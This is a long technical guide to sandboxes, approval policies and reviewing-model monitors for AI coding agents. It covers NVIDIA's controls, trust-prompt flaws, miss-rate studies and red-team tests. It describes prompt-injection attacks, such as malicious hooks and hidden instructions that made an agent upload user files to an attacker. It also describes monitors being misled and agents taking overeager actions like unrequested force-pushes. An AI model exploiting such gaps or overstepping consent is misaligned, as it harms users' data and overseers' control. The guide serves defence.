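The `never` approval policy turns off prompts but leaves the sandbox mode unchanged, though people easily mistake it for full access. With `read-only`, it suits an automated job that only needs to inspect code, since the agent can't change anything. With `workspace-write`, the agent can edit the project but stays within the sandbox. Only `danger-full-access` with `never` removes both the sandbox and the prompts. A team that wants fewer interruptions should therefore change the approval policy and leave the sandbox mode alone.

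Network access is a third choice within `workspace-write`, and it's easy to allow too much. According to course slides from UT Austin, package installs fail until it is turned on. But OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that turning it on gives commands unrestricted outbound access unless the developer also enables a proxy and lists the permitted addresses.

OpenAI is also testing named profiles to replace the sandbox setting. An example profile in OpenAI's *Permissions* makes the project writable but blocks any file ending in `.env`, where developers often keep passwords. According to the slides, developers should not mix the new profiles with the old sandbox settings.

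### NVIDIA's required and recommended controls

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests the company's AI systems by attacking them, considers three controls mandatory:

- Block network connections except to known-good addresses, so that an attacker can't remove data or take remote control of the machine.
- Block writes outside the project folder, where a changed file might run automatically or redirect private data.
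- Block writes to configuration files wherever they are, including inside the project folder.

The last rule exists because an allowed edit to a configuration file can cause code to run without limits. A settings file may define a hook or the command that starts an MCP server, and products often run both outside the sandbox. An instruction file such as `CLAUDE.md` can also affect the agent's behavior in every later session. If an agent adds a harmful hook and somebody commits the file, the hook can reach everyone who clones the repository. NVIDIA therefore wants developers to edit these files by hand, with no option to approve the agent's changes.

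NVIDIA recommends six further controls:

- Block reads outside the project folder, apart from the few files that the tools need.
- Sandbox the whole code editor, along with hooks, MCP servers and other programs that it starts.
- Use a virtual machine or something similar, so that the agent's code doesn't share a kernel with the host.
- Ask for fresh approval every time an action would cross the boundary, without remembering earlier answers.
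- Supply only the secrets that a task needs, preferably through a separate service.
- Delete or rebuild the sandbox regularly, so that secrets and old code don't build up in it.

On macOS and Linux, none of the five products meets all nine controls by default, because their built-in sandboxes share the host's kernel. When the sandbox is on, all but Copilot restrict internet access by default. The products protect configuration files less consistently. For example, the profile Cursor published in February 2026 leaves the folders for rules, commands and skills writable, although NVIDIA specifically warns about rules and skills. Developers sometimes want an agent to update its own instructions, but under NVIDIA's rule they would have to do it by hand.

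NVIDIA based the guidance on its experience of attacking these systems, but gives no figures for how many attacks each control stops. The guidance also covers only prompt injection, so an agent under all nine controls could still delete the wrong file in the project folder.

### Settings that load before the developer trusts a folder

A repository can contain settings for the agent that opens it. This helps a team give everyone the same hooks and MCP servers, but it also lets a stranger's repository configure the developer's tools. Coding agents therefore usually ask whether the developer trusts a folder before working in it.

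A trust prompt protects the developer only if it appears before the project's settings take effect. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the developer had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer cloned a repository to review a pull request and opened it in Claude Code, which read the project's settings at startup and ran an attacker's hook before showing the trust prompt. Sandboxing the agent's commands would not have helped, because hooks run outside the sandbox and the agent had not yet requested any command.

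Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the developer's answer before it reads or runs project settings. The company advises anyone building a similar tool to treat opening a project with the same suspicion as a request from the internet.

Products handle trust in slightly different ways. Claude Code saves the developer's trust decision for each project folder, but only for the current session if it is started in the home folder. MCP servers defined by a project have their own approval prompt. Codex may stay in read-only mode until the developer trusts the folder. Copilot also asks for confirmation when a session starts, and it ignores sandbox settings in repository files so that a project cannot loosen its own sandbox.

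Accepting the prompt lets the project's hooks run with the developer's access. For an unfamiliar repository, the developer should read its agent settings on the hosting site first, or open it in a disposable virtual machine. A later update might add a hook to a folder the developer already trusts, so teams should review changes to agent settings as carefully as changes to a deployment script.

### Dev containers and local virtual machines

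The built-in sandboxes leave hooks, file tools and other parts of the agent unconfined to different degrees. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* explains that a team can confine all of these parts by running the whole agent inside a container or virtual machine. The agent can then reach only the folders and network addresses that the team makes available to that environment.

A dev container is a container that a project defines for development work, with compilers and other tools already installed. The developer's editor connects to it, and the agent runs inside. OpenAI publishes an example for Codex with a firewall that has a list of permitted addresses. The example also includes bubblewrap, so Codex can keep its own sandbox as a second layer where the container allows it.

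If the container blocks that inner sandbox, the developer can turn the sandbox off and rely on the container alone. OpenAI recommends this only for trusted repositories, because a malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including the developer's Codex credentials. A container also shares the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw could let code escape the container.

Virtual machines have their own kernels, which removes that shared weakness, but they take longer to start and use more memory. Cursor rejected them on macOS for these reasons, and rejected containers because they would limit agents to Linux programs. NVIDIA thinks the overhead of virtualization is often small next to the time spent waiting for the model. Both can be right, because starting a machine for every short command would be irritating, but a team can start one in the morning and use it all day. NVIDIA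 suggests rebuilding such machines on a schedule, such as weekly.

The lightweight sandbox cplt competes with Docker-based ones. Its makers say that local policy often blocks Docker on company laptops, but they concede that Docker gives stronger isolation in some environments.

Anthropic's experience with Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, shows some less obvious drawbacks of running an agent in a virtual machine. The first version ran entirely inside one on the user's computer, with access to a folder the user chose, so the product stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop outside, so the agent could still respond and help with the error, but kept code execution inside. Customers' security teams also complained that their monitoring software could not track activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic provides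 logs afterwards, but these don't replace live monitoring.

Neither a container nor a virtual machine protects the files that the team shares with it. Under Docker's *Organization filesystem access policies*, administrators can choose which folders a sandbox can mount, but not which files inside them an agent can change. Claude Cowork has an option that lets the agent read and write files in a folder but not delete them. This option would have prevented the deletion of `.env.old` in Qu and colleagues' test, though an agent could still have overwritten the file.

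A built-in sandbox with restricted reads is usually enough for a team's own repositories, and developers are more likely to keep using it than a virtual machine. A virtual machine is worth the trouble when a developer needs to run code from strangers or wants to leave a local agent unattended.

### Fewer interruptions

Companies often promote sandboxes as a way to reduce permission prompts. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut these prompts by 84% in its internal use. In February 2026, Haugland reported that sandboxed agents in Cursor stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The two numbers aren't comparable because they count different events in different products. Cursor also doesn't explain whether the two groups of agents were doing similar work.

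Both are company figures, and they measure interruptions rather than how much harm the sandbox prevented. Some of the reduction also follows directly from the design. In Claude Code's auto-allow mode, the harness stops asking about most commands because they run in the sandbox. A team that kept the same file and network limits but had Claude Code ask about each command would be no less protected, though its interruptions would fall by much less.

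Developers may lose little protection by giving up those prompts, since Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of them. Claude Code still asks before a command deletes the home folder or other critical locations. It would not ask before deleting an ordinary file in the project folder, so developers still need to commit or back up their work first.

Sandboxes can cause interruptions when an agent can't tell why a command failed. In Cursor's internal tests, agents kept retrying blocked commands without asking for more access. The engineers changed the harness so that the error message included the restriction that blocked the command and sometimes a recommendation to request permission. After that, agents recovered much more easily and did better on the tests.

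## Deciding who approves the actions that cross the limits

Some tasks need an action that the sandbox or the team's rules don't cover, such as contacting a new server or pushing a branch. A person or a reviewing model can decide each time. If the team wants no approver, it has to choose a fixed response for the harness to apply. Claude Code's `bypassPermissions` mode lets almost everything run, while its `dontAsk` mode refuses any tool call that would otherwise produce a prompt. Codex's `never` policy also amounts to a refusal as long as the sandbox stays on.

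Automatically refusing every action that crosses the limits suits an automated job with predictable needs, such as running the tests on every pull request. Automatically approving them all removes the check, and it is common. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions in June 2026 started in `bypassPermissions` mode. For many developers, having a model review these actions would therefore add a check where there was none.

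### How closely people read permission prompts

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. In August, it reported 97% without explaining the difference. Most prompts concern routine commands, so even a careful reader would approve nearly all of them, and the approval rate alone can't show whether anyone reads them. OpenAI's reviewing model approves about 99% of the requests it receives, which OpenAI presents as a strength of the model.

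Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. The agent presents a plan once, in ordinary language, whereas it can issue hundreds of permission prompts a day. But users also reject plans to ask for revisions, so many rejections probably concern design rather than safety. The rejections show that people read plans, but people might still miss a dangerous step in one.

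In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. This may be because heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but the result gives little reason to think that warning people about the risks will make them read approval prompts. The answers are self-reported, and the sample does not represent developers in general.

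Developers also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of Claude Code sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong, but The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

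Interrupting works well when an agent has misunderstood the task. In Anthropic's classification, the most common reason people gave for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction. But interrupting is a poor defence against a single destructive command, which may finish before anyone reacts.

### How auto mode reviews an action

Anthropic's *Permission modes* gives the order of checks in Claude Code's auto mode as of November 2026. The description of the two-part review dates from March.

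1. Claude Code applies the team's own rules. A deny rule blocks the call, an ask rule usually prompts the developer, and a narrow allow rule lets the call run. Auto mode suspends broad allow rules, such as one for every Python command, because they would let almost anything skip review.
2. Read-only actions and edits inside the project folder run without review. Edits to protected configuration files don't get this exemption, and the first read outside the project prompts the developer.
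3. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewing model, including shell commands and web requests. A fast first check answers only yes or no, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. A call that passes this check runs immediately.
4. If the first check flags the call, the model receives the same material again, this time with an instruction to reason carefully. This slower check clears most of the false alarms.
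5. If the second check also fails the call, Claude Code refuses it and gives the agent a reason, so that the agent can look for a safer route. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the developer.

During an unattended run, Claude Code has nobody to prompt for approval. In March, it ended such a run when the run reached either threshold. By November, it refused the blocked action but let the agent keep working. A team that relied on the old behaviour to stop a misbehaving agent now needs another way to do it.

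Claude Code sends the reviewing model the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's `CLAUDE.md` file. It leaves out the agent's explanations, because they might include arguments such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier". It also leaves out tool output, where planted instructions usually appear. When Anthropic tried including both, the reviewing model got worse at catching overeager actions. But without them, if an agent asks to delete job abc123, the reviewing model can't determine whether that name came from a search of the cluster or the agent made it up.

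Two further checks cover what this one leaves out. A separate probe scans tool output for planted instructions and attaches a warning before the agent reads it. The reviewing model also checks any task that the agent hands to a second agent. Without this check, the second agent would treat the first agent's instructions as a user's request, and everything in them would seem authorized.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

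Codex offers a similar feature, which OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The sandbox and the approval policy stay the same. When the agent asks to do something outside the sandbox, Codex sends the request to a second agent instead of the developer. Actions inside the sandbox run without review.

Auto mode doesn't depend on a sandbox in this way. A developer can use both, but Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so in many sessions the reviewing model is the main limit on shell commands. A mistake by the model then exposes everything in the developer's account.

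OpenAI's reviewer also gets more material than Anthropic's. As of May 2026, Codex showed it tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can look up missing facts too, such as where the name of job abc123 came from. The drawback is that it reads text that outsiders may have written. Codex stops the agent's turn after 3 denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews. The developer can approve one denied action for a single retry, but the reviewer can still refuse it.

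In April 2026, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, published OpenAI's own results. They illustrate the feature with 10,000 actions from internal use:

- 9,280 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.
- 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7.
- After 4 of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other 3, it stopped and asked a person.

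Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 requests, which is how OpenAI gets its figure of roughly 200 times fewer stops. But the sandbox had already handled 93% of the actions, so a team with a badly fitted sandbox would send the reviewer far more requests. In that case, OpenAI recommends fixing the sandbox boundary first.

The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections. The 99.3% figure covers three types of attack and falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, but Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer allowed those cases mostly because they weren't serious enough to deny. To measure friction, they looked at requests that users had approved, and the reviewer approved 99.1%. Some of the other 0.9% may have deserved a refusal, so that figure isn't quite a false-alarm rate.

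OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. The company does not expect this kind of system to ever give firm guarantees.

### People and a reviewing model on the same commands

The most direct comparison between people and a reviewing model is Anthropic's August 2026 study of 1,053 paid testers. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Anthropic showed each tester a dangerous command by altering only the text of one prompt, so nothing harmful ran if they approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

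Anthropic published the totals and the number of commands that only one side blocked. The other cells follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People blocked 13.6% of the commands and auto mode blocked 89.0%. If a block from either had been enough to stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Having a person review every prompt after the reviewing model would have caught 6 more commands out of more than a thousand.

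A second check is most useful when it catches what the first one misses. Here, people refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it let through. The cases that were hard for the model seem to have been hard for people too.

The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue doesn't explain every bad approval, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

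The 13.6% may not apply to a working team. The testers had no customers and no code of their own to lose, so they were probably less careful than a developer working on a production system, although being watched may have made them more careful. Testing with "clearly dangerous" commands also favors a model that checks commands against a list of dangerous types. In harder cases, the danger depends on what the user meant, which the developer knows better than any model. An approver that refused every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands either side refused.

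Anthropic has an interest in the result. It published the study in the announcement that made auto mode the default, which also claimed that teams using auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. Still, it's hard to see how the setting alone could have produced a gap as large as 800 against 6.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained production-level harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. A model also graded the sessions, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

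### How often the reviewing model is wrong

Anthropic's March article reports that auto mode had a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees and a miss rate of 17% on 52 real overeager actions, or about nine misses. Because there were so few overeager actions, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%.

The true miss rate could also lie outside that interval. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the same set to tune the first check and to decide what the model should read, which tends to make results look better than they would on new cases. The model tested was Sonnet 4.6, though, and by November the default reviewer was the newer Sonnet 5.

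The two rates mean little without knowing how common dangerous actions are. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls and 10 of them are dangerous, which is an assumption and not a measured rate. The expected results would be:

| Approver | Dangerous calls stopped | Dangerous calls allowed | Harmless calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (everything runs) | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| A person, at the testers' rate | 1.4 | 8.6 | Not reported |
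| Auto mode's first check alone | 9.3 | 0.7 | 849 |
| Auto mode's two checks | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 |

The second check therefore removes about 800 false alarms but lets through roughly one more dangerous call. The confidence interval for the number of dangerous calls allowed is 0.9 to 3. The row for a person comes from a different and probably easier set of commands, so it is only a rough comparison.

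With both checks, auto mode would block about 48 of the 10,000 calls, only about 8 of them dangerous. If only one call were dangerous, about 40 of the 41 blocks would be false alarms. Anthropic quotes a customer, Gusto, where about 10% of sessions include a denial, as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". At these rates, most of those denials could equally be false alarms. Developers who learn that blocks are usually mistakes may start to override them as automatically as they once approved prompts.

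In most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the history on the shared server. Anthropic tried rewording the model's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

A stricter standard for consent is easy to write. Under the rubric in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), "go ahead" counts as permission for what the agent has just proposed. An enthusiastic question, silence, an earlier approval of different work, and the agent's own view that the user "clearly wanted" the change do not count. Auto mode's November rules are similar. "You can force-push" no longer clears a block, because the user also has to name the branch.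 The approval normally covers one action. Anthropic's documentation gives no new miss rate for these rules.

A reviewing model can miss most dangerous actions when the user's consent is unclear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of auto mode, used 128 prompts in which the user's aim was clear but the target, the risk or the possible extent of the damage was not. The agent's work on these prompts produced 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of the dangerous ones (confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

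Part of the problem was that auto mode doesn't review edits to project files, which made up 93 of the 253 cases. But even among the 160 actions the model did review, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues say this reflects a different workload and doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, which seems right, since they chose the prompts to be ambiguous. But developers often give agents vague instructions. A request that names the exact branch or folder gives the reviewing model something definite to compare the action with.

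### Tests by Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs

Anthropic also brought in two outside firms. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared the successful attacks with Anthropic, which then improved auto mode, mainly by giving the model more context, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught.

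Across the shared and withheld attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That includes attacks Anthropic had already seen and fixed, so the withheld attacks are the better test. If their miss rate also started at 12%, the changes would have brought it down to about 8%. Anthropic says the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and warns against using 7% as the miss rate for ordinary work.

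Neither company says who paid for the test. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) calls it a pilot, gives no figures and invites other developers to contact Apollo about similar work. Apollo also sells a monitoring product. Apollo's account is most useful for the questions it leaves open, such as what counts as a user's authorization when a task runs for days.

The 720 failed injection attempts in the Trajectory Labs test came from only 72 scenarios, each run ten times. The firm withheld the scenarios from Anthropic, which had commissioned the test. It had tuned the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model not in the reported results. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 resisted every attempt in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03% with Codex's Full Access mode.

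The true success rate could be above zero even though all 720 attempts failed. If the attempts were independent, the rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.4%. But the ten runs of each scenario mostly repeat the same attack. Treating the 72 scenarios as the sample raises the limit to about 4%, because if 4% of such attacks worked, there would still be a 5% chance that all 72 would fail. Both limits assume that future attacks will resemble the ones tested. A real attacker could tune an attack against the current models, which the test didn't do.

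The test provides little evidence of how well auto mode works, because very few attacks on Anthropic's newest models succeeded even without it. In `bypassPermissions` mode, which has no reviewing model, the average attack success rate was only 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, it represents about two successes in 2,160 attempts. More attacks succeeded against OpenAI's model without review, and auto-review cut that number by about two thirds.

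The comparison with OpenAI needs the same caution. All the products used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. Anthropic also notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results appeared, which could change the results. It is sensible for a team to treat a reviewing model as a second layer and keep the limits on secrets and outside contact.

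### Which actions should still go to a person

For routine work by a supervised local agent, a reviewing model inside a sandbox is a better default than a prompt for every command. The evidence suggests that it catches far more clear dangers than a tired developer does, and it doesn't use up the attention that people need for the decisions that matter. A person should still decide when an agent wants to:

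- deploy to production, run a migration there, publish a package or merge into the main branch;
- delete or overwrite something that has no tested backup;
- grant access to a system or change the agent's own limits;
- send private data, or a message in the company's name, to somebody outside the team.

Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Auto mode blocks many of the listed actions by default, but the reviewing model can lift some of those blocks when it finds what looks like consent, and it tends to misjudge whether consent was given.

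The defaults also change. In March, Anthropic's block rules covered pushing directly to the main branch. By November, auto mode let an agent push to any ordinary branch of the current repository, including the main one, unless another rule applied. A team that wants a person to approve these pushes can add an ask rule, which also works in auto mode. Branch protection on GitHub is stronger because it doesn't depend on how the agent writes the command.

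*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a similar division on a platform where coding agents run scientific computing jobs. In the platform's "approve" mode, agents can freely edit files in the user's workflow and data folders. They need approval to write anywhere else in the home folder, because doing so could change their own permissions. Submitting a job always needs approval, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine shell commands.

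People will still read prompts poorly even when there are fewer of them. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers refused only about one dangerous command in six. The team should therefore handle approval of the most serious actions outside these prompts. A pull request gives a colleague time to read a change, and someone who has to run a migration themselves has more reason to look at the script than someone who only presses Enter to approve it.

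Teams will want to shorten the list of actions that need approval as they come to trust an agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends widening an agent's authority for one class of action at a time, with a separate record of outcomes for each. It mentions one practitioner's proposal to stop asking once people approve about 95% of requests in a class unchanged, but notes that no measurement supports this cutoff. Since Claude Code users approve 97% of all prompts, almost any class of action would pass. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure rather than growing trust. It would be better to count how often approved actions later had to be undone, and to have a person approve irreversible actions whatever the count.

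### Showing the true target in a prompt

A person can make a useful decision only if the approval prompt explains what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had not given the user enough information. Prompts usually show the command but not its effect on files, so `python3 setup.py` looks routine whatever the script contains.

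Suppose an agent is about to delete old branches from the shared server. A typical approval prompt shows a long git command containing a pattern. A better one would show that the command deletes 14 branches from the team's GitHub repository, that colleagues created five of them, and that two contain unmerged work. The developer could compare that with what they asked for without interpreting the pattern.

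In general, a prompt should show:

- **The resolved target.** This means the full path after following any links and filling in any variables, or the exact server, account and branch. It should also state whether the target is a test or production system, and whether a repository is public.
- **The extent.** For a deletion, the prompt should give the number of files or records and list the ones that git doesn't track.
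- **The way back.** *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts show whether the user can recover from an action. Such a line would have marked `.env.old` in Qu and colleagues' test as having no other copy.

Claude Code already collects some of this information. When a write goes through a link, it finds the file that would change and prompts the developer if that file is protected. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, it runs `git status` and passes the result to the reviewing model. Auto mode also blocks a forced deletion if the target is a variable whose value isn't visible, until the agent writes out the path or the user names it. A person answering a prompt needs the same facts as the reviewing model.

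An approval prompt can't list everything an unfamiliar script will do, because the harness can't determine this before the script runs. The prompt should label the effect as unknown, and the developer should run the script in the sandbox or on a disposable copy first.

An approval should also apply only to the action shown for review. If the agent or a hook changes the command afterwards, the harness should request approval again. Codex limits its override to the exact action that the reviewer denied, and Claude Code can refuse a call that a hook altered after the review.

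## Running autonomous agents in cloud containers

A cloud agent can't misuse the files and logins on the developer's computer, but the team still has to decide what the remote machine can contact, which branches the agent can change, and who checks the result.

### One task from assignment to merge

Take one of the 40 dependency upgrades from the ten-person team's list. A cloud agent would typically handle it in seven steps:

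1. **A developer assigns the task.** Only people with write access to a repository can start GitHub's Copilot cloud agent there, and GitHub says the agent never sees comments from anyone else. A stranger therefore can't direct the agent by commenting on a pull request. An outsider's bug report can still reach it if a developer assigns that report.
2. **The provider creates a machine and copies the repository onto it.** The developer's other projects, personal documents and saved logins stay on the laptop.
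3. **A setup script installs the dependencies.** The agent then needs less network access later. OpenAI's *Codex* explains that Codex cloud supplies secrets only during setup and removes them before the agent starts, so planted text can't lead the agent to reveal them.
4. **The agent edits the code and runs the tests with restricted network access.** If it follows planted instructions or runs a malicious package, there are fewer places to send the code.
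5. **The agent pushes its work to its own branch.** The main version stays as it was, and the team can discard a bad attempt by deleting the branch.
6. **A person reviews the pull request and merges it.** Copilot can't approve or merge its own work, and the developer who requested the work can't approve it either. By default, automated pipelines also wait until someone with write access has approved them. Otherwise, the agent could gain indirect use of a pipeline's production credentials. Goel adds that a pipeline's logs may also contain tokens the agent can read.
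7. **The provider destroys the machine.** This removes anything a malicious package installed there, but it can't recover data that has already left.

### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

An ordinary container shares the host's kernel, so code that exploits a kernel flaw may be able to take over the host and reach its other containers.

gVisor adds a layer between the container and the host. It handles most of the program's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the host's kernel, so an attacker usually has to get through gVisor before reaching the host. Programs that make many system calls run more slowly, and a few don't work at all.

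A virtual machine has its own kernel, running on simulated hardware that a program called a hypervisor controls. Code that takes over this kernel still needs a flaw in the hypervisor or the simulated hardware to escape. Cursor's *Security overview* names Firecracker as the basis of Cursor's cloud agents. Firecracker runs small virtual machines with very few simulated devices. They start faster than ordinary virtual machines and give an attacker fewer places to look for flaws.

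Stronger isolation matters most to a provider that runs many customers' code on the same hardware. Anthropic uses gVisor for code that Claude runs in its chat product, where the main concern is protecting the company's infrastructure and keeping customers apart. It reports that gVisor and the hypervisors in its products have been reliable, and that the part that failed was an allow-list proxy it built itself.

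Every connection through the boundary also weakens the isolation. Docker gives each of its agent sandboxes a separate kernel, but a sandbox can also connect to the program that manages the developer's SSH keys. Code inside the sandbox can't read the keys, but it can use that program to sign things with them. A team choosing a cloud agent should therefore spend more time on the network and credential settings than on the type of machine.

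### Four cloud agents compared

The table compares the machines and their network access. It draws on GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, Anthropic's *cloud environments*, Cursor's *Secrets & Network* and related pages from the same companies.

| | Copilot cloud agent (June–August 2026) | Codex cloud (March–May 2026) | Claude Code on the web (November 2026) | Cursor cloud agents (September 2026) |
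|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Machine** | Temporary GitHub Actions environment | Container | Virtual machine | Firecracker virtual machine |
| **Setup** | Firewall does not apply | Full internet access | Needs network access that permits the package registries | Can save the result as a snapshot for later runs |
| **Default network access for the agent** | GitHub's recommended list | Off | Package registries and other listed domains | Open |
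| **Tightest network setting** | The team's own list, plus hosts Copilot needs for GitHub | Off | None, apart from separate routes such as those to Anthropic and GitHub | The team's own list, plus Cursor and code-hosting services |

Cursor argues that an unattended agent on an isolated machine can be safer than one on a laptop if it has few permissions and restricted network access. That's reasonable, but Cursor's cloud agents run every command without asking, and they have open internet access until the team restricts it.

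In Copilot and Codex, a package's install script can contact any address during setup, even if the agent later works offline. The machine may already hold the repository by then, so a malicious script could send out the source code. The setup script should install only exact package versions that the team already trusts.

Administrators choose which repositories Cursor's app can use, and developers can start agents only on those they can already access. Limiting where Anthropic's GitHub app is installed doesn't restrict Claude Code sessions in the same way. As of September 2026, Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web* warned that a session could access any repository available to the connected GitHub account, so the team has to limit that account's access.

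**Pushing to branches.** Copilot can push to only one branch per task, either a new branch whose name starts with `copilot/` or the branch of the pull request where a developer asked for help. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* similarly stated that Claude could push only to the session's current branch. By November, Anthropic's proxy no longer limited which branches a push could update, so a session could update the main branch directly unless GitHub's rules prevented it.

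**Merging.** Cursor's agents open draft pull requests for a person to review. The developer who requested the change may be able to mark the draft ready and merge it without a second person reading it. The team should protect the main branch on GitHub and require approval from someone other than that developer. These rules apply to every product in the table, including Codex, and stay in place if the company switches to another agent.

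Some features let an agent keep acting after it opens a pull request. With auto-fix on, Claude watches for failed checks and review comments, pushes fixes, and may reply under the developer's name. Some repositories have automation that deploys infrastructure when someone posts a particular comment, and a reply from Claude could trigger it. Anthropic suggests that developers consider turning auto-fix off in those repositories.

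### What a domain allow-list permits

A domain allow-list names the hosts that programs on the machine can contact. When a program makes a request, a firewall or proxy compares the host's name with the list and blocks the request if there is no match. As of August 2026, GitHub switched on a recommended list for Copilot by default. It permits:

- package repositories for common operating systems, such as Debian and Ubuntu;
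- container registries, such as Docker Hub;
- package registries for twelve programming languages;
- certificate authorities, which programs use to check that a secure connection is genuine;
- the hosts that supply browsers for Playwright, a tool for testing web pages.

A team can add a domain or a full web address to the allow-list. In GitHub's example, adding the domain `packages.contoso.corp` also permits all its subdomains. Adding `https://packages.contoso.corp/project-1/` permits only HTTPS connections to that exact host, and only to that folder and anything below it.

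GitHub says the firewall covers only processes the agent starts through its shell tool. It doesn't cover setup steps or MCP servers, so an MCP server that fetches web pages could contact hosts that aren't on the allow-list. Copilot enables two MCP servers by default, one for GitHub and one for Playwright, and the team should check what each can reach. GitHub also warns that a sophisticated attack may bypass the firewall.

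Anthropic's list has similar exceptions. Traffic to GitHub and MCP connectors takes separate routes that the list doesn't control. Even with network access set to none, Claude Code can contact Anthropic's API, and Anthropic says data may leave that way.

Even when the allow-list covers a request, it may restrict only the request's destination. Anthropic learned this from an outside report about Claude Cowork. Cowork needed to contact Anthropic's own API, so that address was on its list. The report showed that instructions hidden in a file could lead the agent to upload a user's files through the API to an attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because the address was approved.

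Anthropic now describes an allow-list entry as a "capability grant", because permitting a domain permits everything a program can do there. Anthropic's API answers prompts and also stores files for anyone with an account, so an agent with access to the API could store files in somebody else's account. Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token.

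Cloud storage has the same weakness because many customers share one domain. Cursor's agents upload screenshots and videos to an Amazon storage bucket. Cursor tells teams to permit that exact host and warns against a wildcard entry, which would allow access to every bucket in the same Amazon region. But as of November 2026, Anthropic's default list included the even broader `*.amazonaws.com`, along with wildcard entries for Google and Cloudflare storage. Anthropic's security proxy provides some protection against malicious requests, but it may not recognize an ordinary-looking upload to a stranger's account.

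Some products can restrict what a program does at an approved address. Codex cloud can limit requests to the HTTP methods `GET`, `HEAD` and `OPTIONS`, which normally retrieve information without changing anything. NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* describes a sandbox whose default policy lets an agent read from GitHub but not write to it, so the proxy blocks pushes even if the agent has a valid token. These limits reduce how much data can leak, but a read request can still carry a little out.

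### Narrowing the list for one build

Suppose one of the 40 repositories holds a JavaScript web page. The build uses public npm packages and one private package, and its tests run in a browser. GitHub's recommended list would allow access to the public packages, but also to registries for eleven languages the build doesn't use.

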